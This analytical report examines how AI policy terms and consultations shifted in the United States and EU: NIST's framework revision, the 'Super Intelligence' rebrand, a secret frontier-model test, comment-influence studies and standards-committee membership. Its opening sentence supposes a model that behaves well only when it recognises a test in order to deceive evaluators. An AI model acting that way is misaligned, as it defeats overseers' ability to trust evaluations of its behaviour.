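"Truthful" also has a narrower meaning here than it does for people who worry about AI deception. A model could answer every factual question correctly and still deceive its evaluators by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

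The second principle, on neutrality, uses "bias" in a different sense from NIST's. NIST's sense includes harmful bias that nobody intended, as when a hiring tool rejects women because past employers did. The neutrality principle covers only judgments that developers build in on purpose, so the hiring tool would pass. The only ideology the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it counts the concept of unconscious bias as part of that ideology. A model asked about unconscious bias has to be truthful about a large and disputed body of research, while its developer has to avoid seeming to take a side the order condemns.

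The order shows how much the meaning of "trustworthy" can change without anyone redefining the word. In 2023 it stood for NIST's seven characteristics, while this order attaches only two conditions to it, truthfulness and neutrality. A government is entitled to decide what it buys, and a rule against hidden political slant in software that answers the public's questions is defensible. The order is also modest in scope, since it leaves out private sales. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the order as keeping out models with "ideological biases or social agendas", repeating the complaint in the January 2025 order.

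### The framework's unfinished revision

In June 2026, eleven months after the Action Plan, NIST's web page on the framework still described version 1.0 as "being revised". In version 1.0, NIST had promised a formal review no later than 2028, with input from the people who use the framework. The White House brought the revision forward and decided some of its content before any such review.

Meanwhile, NIST kept building on the 2023 text. On 7 April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a supplement for operators of essential services. It will use the trustworthiness characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF", with a link to the 2023 version. Sheh and Stanley, both NIST staff members, write that using AI in such settings depends on systems "being worthy of trust", which is close to how the HLEG would have put it in 2019.

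The note's examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits, robots with fail-safe controllers, and software that degrades gracefully and alerts a human supervisor when conditions turn bad. None concerns bias or fairness. That may reflect the White House's instructions, or the fact that discrimination is less likely to arise in running a power station than in running a bank. The note doesn't mention loss of control either, although a commenter could raise it under fail-safe operation or human oversight. NIST invites comments through seminars, working sessions and responses to drafts, and it asks in particular about terms that cause confusion.

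### Zero drafts

While NIST was revising its existing texts under presidential direction, it was also testing a more open way to write new ones. It calls the results "zero drafts", meaning drafts of a standard written before a standards committee starts work. NIST began the project in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long to develop and that too few kinds of people help write them.

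NIST proposes topics and asks anyone interested which to choose. For each chosen topic, it publishes a concept paper, collects responses, writes a draft and revises it after further comment. It then submits the revised draft to a private standards body as a proposal. Organisations can also offer to host listening sessions. All submissions become part of the public record, and NIST may credit significant contributions in the final text.

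The pilot covers two topics, the documentation that developers publish about models and data sets, and methods for testing AI systems. The documentation topic reached a full public draft in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September, and NIST described the next version as "possibly final". The testing draft was still an outline. NIST intends it as a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements, so it probably won't specify what a developer should test for. A proposal to map the basic concepts and terminology of AI systems was left out of the pilot, though NIST may return to it.

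In 2022, NIST adopted definitions of safety and reliability that standards committees had agreed largely out of public view. Zero drafts could instead bring wording from an open process into the committees. But NIST expects its drafts to change during formal standardisation, when the public can no longer compare comments with the text. A commenter could persuade NIST to include a sentence, then see it removed a year later without finding out who objected.

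### "Frontier model" by secret test

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), departed furthest from public drafting. It sets up a voluntary scheme for developers of the most capable models. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide whether a new model counts as a frontier model. Developers can ask in advance how the NSA is likely to classify a model still in development.

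Keeping the definition secret stops companies from tuning their models to score just under the threshold, and it avoids showing other countries which abilities worry American intelligence agencies. But outsiders can't correct a definition they can't read. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is crude, but critics can point this out because the threshold is public.

### "Super Intelligence"

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that government documents would call it "super intelligence" from then on. The same day, a State Department official emailed staff of the bureau that handles US missions to international organisations, telling them to change every reference. The Associated Press obtained the email and quotes it in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (ABC News, 2026).

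The White House's executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 29 September. The only consultation before it was a poll of Trump's followers. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes on Truth Social favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's account, *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), places the poll on X and lists "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" among the options, so there may have been two polls.

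Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms wherever the order applies. Statutes, existing regulations, contracts and earlier documents keep their wording.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" by borrowing the 2020 law's definition of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions serve "human-defined objectives". Congress had taken it nearly unchanged from the OECD's 2019 principles. NIST and the OECD both dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the EU left it out of the AI Act. The order's definition includes spam filters, but it is a rather poor fit for the systems that people who fear superintelligence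 have in mind, which pick up goals nobody gave them.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the 28 November deadline. The proposal goes to the president, so he may have delivered it without publishing it. A week after the deadline, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the one in force.

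The content of that proposal matters more than the name. Wiley expects it to affect the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards as well as federal research funding. If Congress limited the definition to very capable systems, NIST's mandate might no longer clearly cover a credit-scoring program, but keeping the present scope would apply every duty written for Super Intelligence to spam filters.

### NIST's draft on attacks

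NIST's draft of 9 November, a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, shows how the order changes a technical text. The taxonomy covers attacks that fool, corrupt or extract information from AI systems, and defences against them. The previous edition, from March 2025, was a "NIST AI" report. The new one is an "SI report", numbered in a different series, and has an index of "Agentic SI Attacks".

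An agentic system takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending email or running code. In the draft, "attacks on Agentic SI Systems" refers to attacks on tools that companies already use, but a reader who knows the research literature could easily take it to mean attacks on machines smarter than people. NIST writes in its notice that the terminology is consistent with that literature and should give the field a common language. That is true of nearly every term in the notice except "SI," the term for the technology itself.

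The draft is open to public comment. Commenters with a good argument could persuade NIST to reclassify an attack or rewrite a glossary entry, but not to restore "AI", because NIST did not choose that change and cannot reverse it.

The zero drafts raise a similar problem. NIST published its documentation draft as an "AI" standard in July. If the order covers the next version, NIST will have to use "SI" in it and then offer it to standards committees that use "AI" throughout.

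### Two meanings of superintelligence

AI researchers and companies use "superintelligence", written as one word, as a specific term. Giella describes it as a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities and quotes a company founder who defines it as surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field". Alexandr Wang of Meta finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. In 2019, the HLEG listed superintelligence in a footnote as a long-term risk that many of its members considered unrealistic.

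The White House gave different reasons for using the word. According to the order, current systems go far beyond imitating human intelligence to amplify human ingenuity, and the new name better captures their "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". These reasons have some merit, since AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, and "artificial" never described them very well. But the reasons support a new name only for the strongest systems, and the order applies it to all of them.

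Misalignment disappeared from NIST's Profile because it was deleted. The term "superintelligence" is now everywhere, but the order defines it so broadly that it no longer identifies the frontier risk. Under that definition, a comment asking NIST to address the risk of losing control of superintelligence would also cover medical scanners and route planners. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, called in early December for a ban on superintelligence, which in the government's official vocabulary would be a ban on AI. Trump's own remarks shift between the two meanings. On 4 December he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

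Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, tried to restore the distinction. He predicted that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence, which is roughly how the industry uses the word.

### California and uneven use

The day after Trump signed the order, California governor Gavin Newsom signed one telling state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", whatever name Washington gives the technology. The dispute is partly political theatre, but it has practical effects. A developer in California has to report to the state about its AI and may have to describe the same model to a federal agency as SI. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations must now manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some legal settings and perhaps not in others. Wiley adds that federal terms may drift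 away from international standards and companies' own compliance programmes.

Agencies have switched at different speeds. The order sets no deadline, so an agency that still writes "AI" on its website has broken no rule. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of how federal websites and officials respond to the order, records that on 2 October the government's site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, the site was titled SI.gov and did not use "AI". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. Newsroom America notes that the Pentagon announced a project in the old terms the day after the order. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence"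 as one word, which has a different meaning in the industry.

Giella found on 6 December that officials were mostly complying, and that "Super Intelligence" and "AI" often appeared on the same page. The State Department introduces Pax Silica, a programme on AI supply chains, as its main effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down. Half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence have "AI" in their names. "Super Intelligence" has spread less outside the executive branch. A Washington Post analysis, reported in EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026), found the term in one of every 12 sampled posts on AI by Republican politicians.

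The White House has also applied the term retroactively. Inside the Suits points out that the order's fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026 and to the Biden administration's "SI policies", though neither used the term, while the AI Action Plan keeps its title. Anyone comparing versions of American policy will have to check whether new wording reflects a decision about content or only the order.

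### The industry accord

Executives signed a document at the White House on the day of the order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats it as a separate accord, and *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. According to Stanciuc, Trump posted two pages bearing the signatures of Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

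It is unclear whether the accord defines any safety terms. On 4 October, Trump called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Inside the Suits reported that the White House website still had no text of it a day later. The title alone leaves the accord's scope unclear, because companies that promise to police Super Intelligence could mean every product they sell or only systems that none of them has yet built.

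## Who takes part in consultations and whose comments count

When a phrase from a comment letter appears in the next draft, the commenter probably influenced it, but a single case doesn't show how often comments change drafts or whose comments usually do. Some researchers have studied these questions by comparing whole consultations.

### Three governments compared

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined one consultation each in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They chose these countries partly because their governments, unlike Canada's, publish the comments they receive.

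| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Open-weight models | Roadmap for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Official result | Interim response after five months | Report after four months | Final roadmap after six days |

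For each country, they asked how and when the government approached the public, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They then placed the governments on a seven-step scale, adapted from one that public-participation practitioners use, which runs from informing people to letting them decide. All three governments reached the third step, acknowledging the comments, but not the fourth, being "responsive".

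The verdict is most convincing for Colombia. The ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The final roadmap kept the draft's structure and did not mark any changes. The ministry told Moreno by email that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. They may have done so, but outsiders cannot see where the comments were used.

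Australia did much more. Officials held 12 meetings, including an online town hall with 345 participants, and published a response that matched public concerns to planned measures. The government then set up one of these measures, a temporary expert group to design guardrails for AI. Aaronson and Moreno accept that comments influenced the decision to create the group, but still put Australia on the same step as Colombia. A reader could reasonably place it one step higher.

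The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Its officials said they had listened to concerns but did not explain how the comments had shaped their report. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) had already examined this consultation by itself. Many of the individual commenters were anonymous, and these strongly favoured open-source AI. The NTIA argued in its report against restricting open models for now, which was roughly what they wanted.

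The scale therefore measures whether a government shows how it used comments. A government could be persuaded by comments without showing it, or reply carefully to every letter and change nothing. Aaronson and Moreno did not compare drafts line by line, which might have separated the two cases. Their sample is also small, and some of the Australian percentages in their text differ from those in their table.

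They also criticise the low turnout, which was far below one percent of the population in each country. Turnout matters less here than in an election, because one letter with a good argument can be enough to correct a draft. A more serious problem is that most people who reply already follow policy closely.

A Californian working group explained its reasoning better. It published a draft in March 2025 with a feedback form and received more than 60 submissions. Academics, companies and civil-society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the criticism and explains how the group used it. For privacy reasons, the summary names no commenters, so readers cannot tell who asked for a particular change.

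### Evidence in the letters

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, took a larger sample and counted the sources that commenters cite, which are easier to measure. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related notices from 10 US federal agencies, removed short, duplicate and unreadable ones, and used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

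Businesses were the largest group but cited sources less often than any other kind of organisation. In letters of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil-society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did. This is evidence against the common worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match.

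It is weaker evidence against the general worry about company influence because, as Tran and colleagues point out, AI companies also have the advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A company that can meet with officials has less need of footnotes to influence policy.

Tran and colleagues call civil-society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen a policymaker's options, because these groups cite every kind of source more often than businesses do. The data don't establish that the label fits, because the researchers did not examine what each citation was for, and a letter can cite 40 sources that all support one side. Some organisations also cite themselves heavily. Of the 38 commenters who made 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil-society groups and 10 were businesses.

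The sample also leaves out most of the people who wrote in. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80 percent of them from individuals. That makes sense in a study of citations, but the results don't show how much officials heed ordinary people.

Tran and colleagues could not measure influence either, since many of the notices have not led to a rule. They review research on other fields of US regulation, and the findings conflict. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors later found that it did. Studies that use software to compare thousands of comments with final rules find at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what they get.

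A drafter's mention of a comment doesn't prove that the comment changed the text. In Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they do so to build a record that will stand up in court. Voluntary frameworks such as NIST's don't face that legal pressure, so the figure may not apply to them.

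Two studies from 2024 used other methods. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith coded the preferences that companies and other non-state actors expressed about AI regulation in the EU. This method can show what these actors wanted, but not whether they got it. Wei and colleagues used interviews to study how AI companies try to shape policy. Interviews can cover private conversations that produce no letter, but they depend on what interviewees know and choose to tell.

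### The comments on the AI Action Plan

The White House received far more comments on its AI Action Plan than any of these governments had. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses to the request for comments on the plan, which closed on 15 March 2025. It published only 333 responses to its request for ideas on a national AI research plan, according to its page for that request.

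Most of the difference came from artists and other people worried about copyright. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the Action Plan submissions. According to its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 93 percent of them, and about 95 percent of those dealt with AI and copyright. More than 90 percent of the individual submissions were very short and negative, without a substantive proposal. The institute found 721 submissions from organisations and drew 4,784 recommendations from them.

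Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka also used a language model to sort commenters by type and outlook in *The People Have Spoken* (2025). Each comment could get two of six outlook labels, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" or "public interest AI". The researchers tested two models, which agreed on nearly every commenter's type but on only about 85 percent of the outlooks. They also read 45 submissions closely.

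One study found that companies mostly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while civil society stressed risk and accountability. Among the companies, OpenAI and Meta wanted speed and one federal rule in place of state laws, whereas Anthropic wanted mandatory testing for national-security risks. The "civil society" category had 9,318 comments because it included all individuals, as well as trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan. Any statistic for the whole category therefore mostly describes individuals angry about copyright.

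IAPP's *AI in every home*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, compares the finished plan with the comments of 755 organisations.

| What organisations wrote | What the plan did |
|---|---|
| Many wanted AI education and retraining | Included both |
| Many wanted more energy and data centres | Went further, with looser environmental rules |
| Many supported NIST's risk framework | Kept it, but told NIST to delete several subjects |
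| Many wanted guardrails on high-risk uses | No general guardrails |
| Many wanted a federal privacy law | No such law |
| Many raised copyright | Not mentioned |
| A few made "woke AI" a priority | A top priority |

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a similar result with topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together. They found that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns less. More than 90 organisations published a rival "People's AI Action Plan". In the announcement, the AI Now Institute said that "Big Tech interests" had written the official plan.

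The comparisons show that the plan resembles what companies asked for, but the White House had settled its direction in January, before anyone commented. In its request for comments, the White House said the plan would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. Companies that agreed had good reason to write in, and the plan would probably have looked much the same if they hadn't. For example, many organisations had praised NIST's framework as a workable standard, but the deletions NIST was instructed to make follow the president's complaints about ideology.

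Copyright is the clearest test of whether the number of comments affects the outcome. More than 9,000 people wrote in, nearly all of them about copyright, and the plan did not address it. Trump mentioned it in his speech announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not hold back innovation. A president cannot rewrite copyright law with an advisory plan, which is a fair reason for leaving it out. The result also fits earlier research, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, that found mass-comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

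### The standards committee

The Action Plan's commenters can read one another's letters, but outsiders can see much less of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), the body that is turning the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into technical standards. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021. Companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the Act only after the European Commission has approved the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

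CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to work out the membership from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, and identified 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 (16 percent) and civil society for 13 (9 percent).

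These figures are rough. The Commission put the actual membership at more than 200, and Corporate Europe Observatory concedes that it relied on what people wrote about themselves. The Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work on LinkedIn, while a trade-union expert may not mention it.

The European Commission described the committee's makeup differently in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, which followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, concerns the same secrecy. The Commission cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by a group within the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an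 internal platform, so outsiders cannot check who answered. If self-employed consultants counted as independents, that could explain much of the difference between the counts. The Commission admitted that it has no official statistics, because the platform shows only which national institute appointed each expert.

National delegations vote on the drafts, and a company can join the national institute of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced the same view and turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients. The four organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can take part but cannot vote.

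The Commission argues in its defence that standards need people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It adds that critics underrate the role of other participants. For example, the body representing small firms leads the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the one on inclusiveness. The argument from expertise is strong on questions such as how to measure a model's error rate, but much weaker on how many errors are acceptable when the system decides who gets a loan, because engineers have no special knowledge of that.

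### "Risk" and "trustworthiness" in the drafts

Outsiders can't trace how the committee's definition of trustworthiness changed, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on them. The best-documented dispute is about a related term, "risk". In the international standards of ISO and IEC, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. Chris McClean had warned NIST about a similar problem in 2022.

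The dispute centred on ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that some members wanted to adopt for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also editing the European text on the same subject. The Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, so the companies lost on this point, but the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, since large companies have even more influence at ISO, but they offered no direct evidence.

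The drafts were already late. The committee approved two technical documents in 2024, on data quality and on unwanted bias, but neither is a standard, as *Standardised bias?* notes. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedure. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, data sets and bias, and that critics object that fewer people draft them. CEN and CENELEC kept the public enquiry at the end, in which anyone from a member country can comment. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new December 2025 calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The delay was one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

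Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and her co-author Shaw propose taking politically disputed subjects away from such committees. They want the Commission to preside over "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, but the Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

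### Groups concerned with extreme risk

Few groups focus mainly on catastrophic risks from AI, but those that do comment persistently, and some of their wording now appears in official texts. They could be considered over- or under-represented depending on what they are compared with, and nobody has published the data needed for a good comparison.

Groups that warn AI could threaten humanity's survival did take part in the Action Plan consultation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that AI could cause human extinction, and called for coordination with China. The campaign group ControlAI warned in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) that AI matching people at all economically valuable work might be two to four years away and could threaten the survival of humanity. Carvão and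 colleagues describe safety advocates as a smaller but tightly knit coalition, but their label is too broad to use for counting these groups. One of their two main examples is Intel, which wrote about security features in chips. IFP's category "evidence of risks", with 605 recommendations, is also too broad, since it covers everything from incident reports to explainable models.

These groups seem well represented relative to the number of organisations in the field. The Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley researchers wrote to NIST at nearly every stage, which few rights groups did. These groups have far less money and fewer people than the companies. Comparing their representation with public opinion would require surveys that ask directly about catastrophe. In the 2023 survey of 21 countries that Aaronson and Moreno cite, people's concerns included jobs, human autonomy, democracy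 and human rights.

Some groups' influence is easier to see than their numbers because they use unusual phrases, such as those NIST copied from the Future of Life Institute. A disability group that asks for "accessible" systems may succeed just as often without leaving a trace, since many other people use the same word. Counting textual matches therefore tends to exaggerate the influence of groups with a specialist vocabulary.

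Some people with these concerns were also drafters, which can have more influence than any letter. They included one member of the EU's 2018 expert group and several chairs of its code of practice. This seems less true of JTC 21. The active civil-society groups that the Commission named there were 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, which work on children's rights, equality and fair algorithms. The committee works on high-risk systems rather than the most capable models, so extreme-risk groups have less reason to spend years there.

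IFP has put the Action Plan recommendations in a searchable database. Someone could get a better count of the organisations that raised loss of control or misalignment by reading the 721 organisations' submissions. Comparing those organisations' requests with the plan would not settle whether the White House listened to them, because the plan's passages on controlling AI and testing for weapons risks match what Anthropic, several think tanks and the government's own testing center already wanted.
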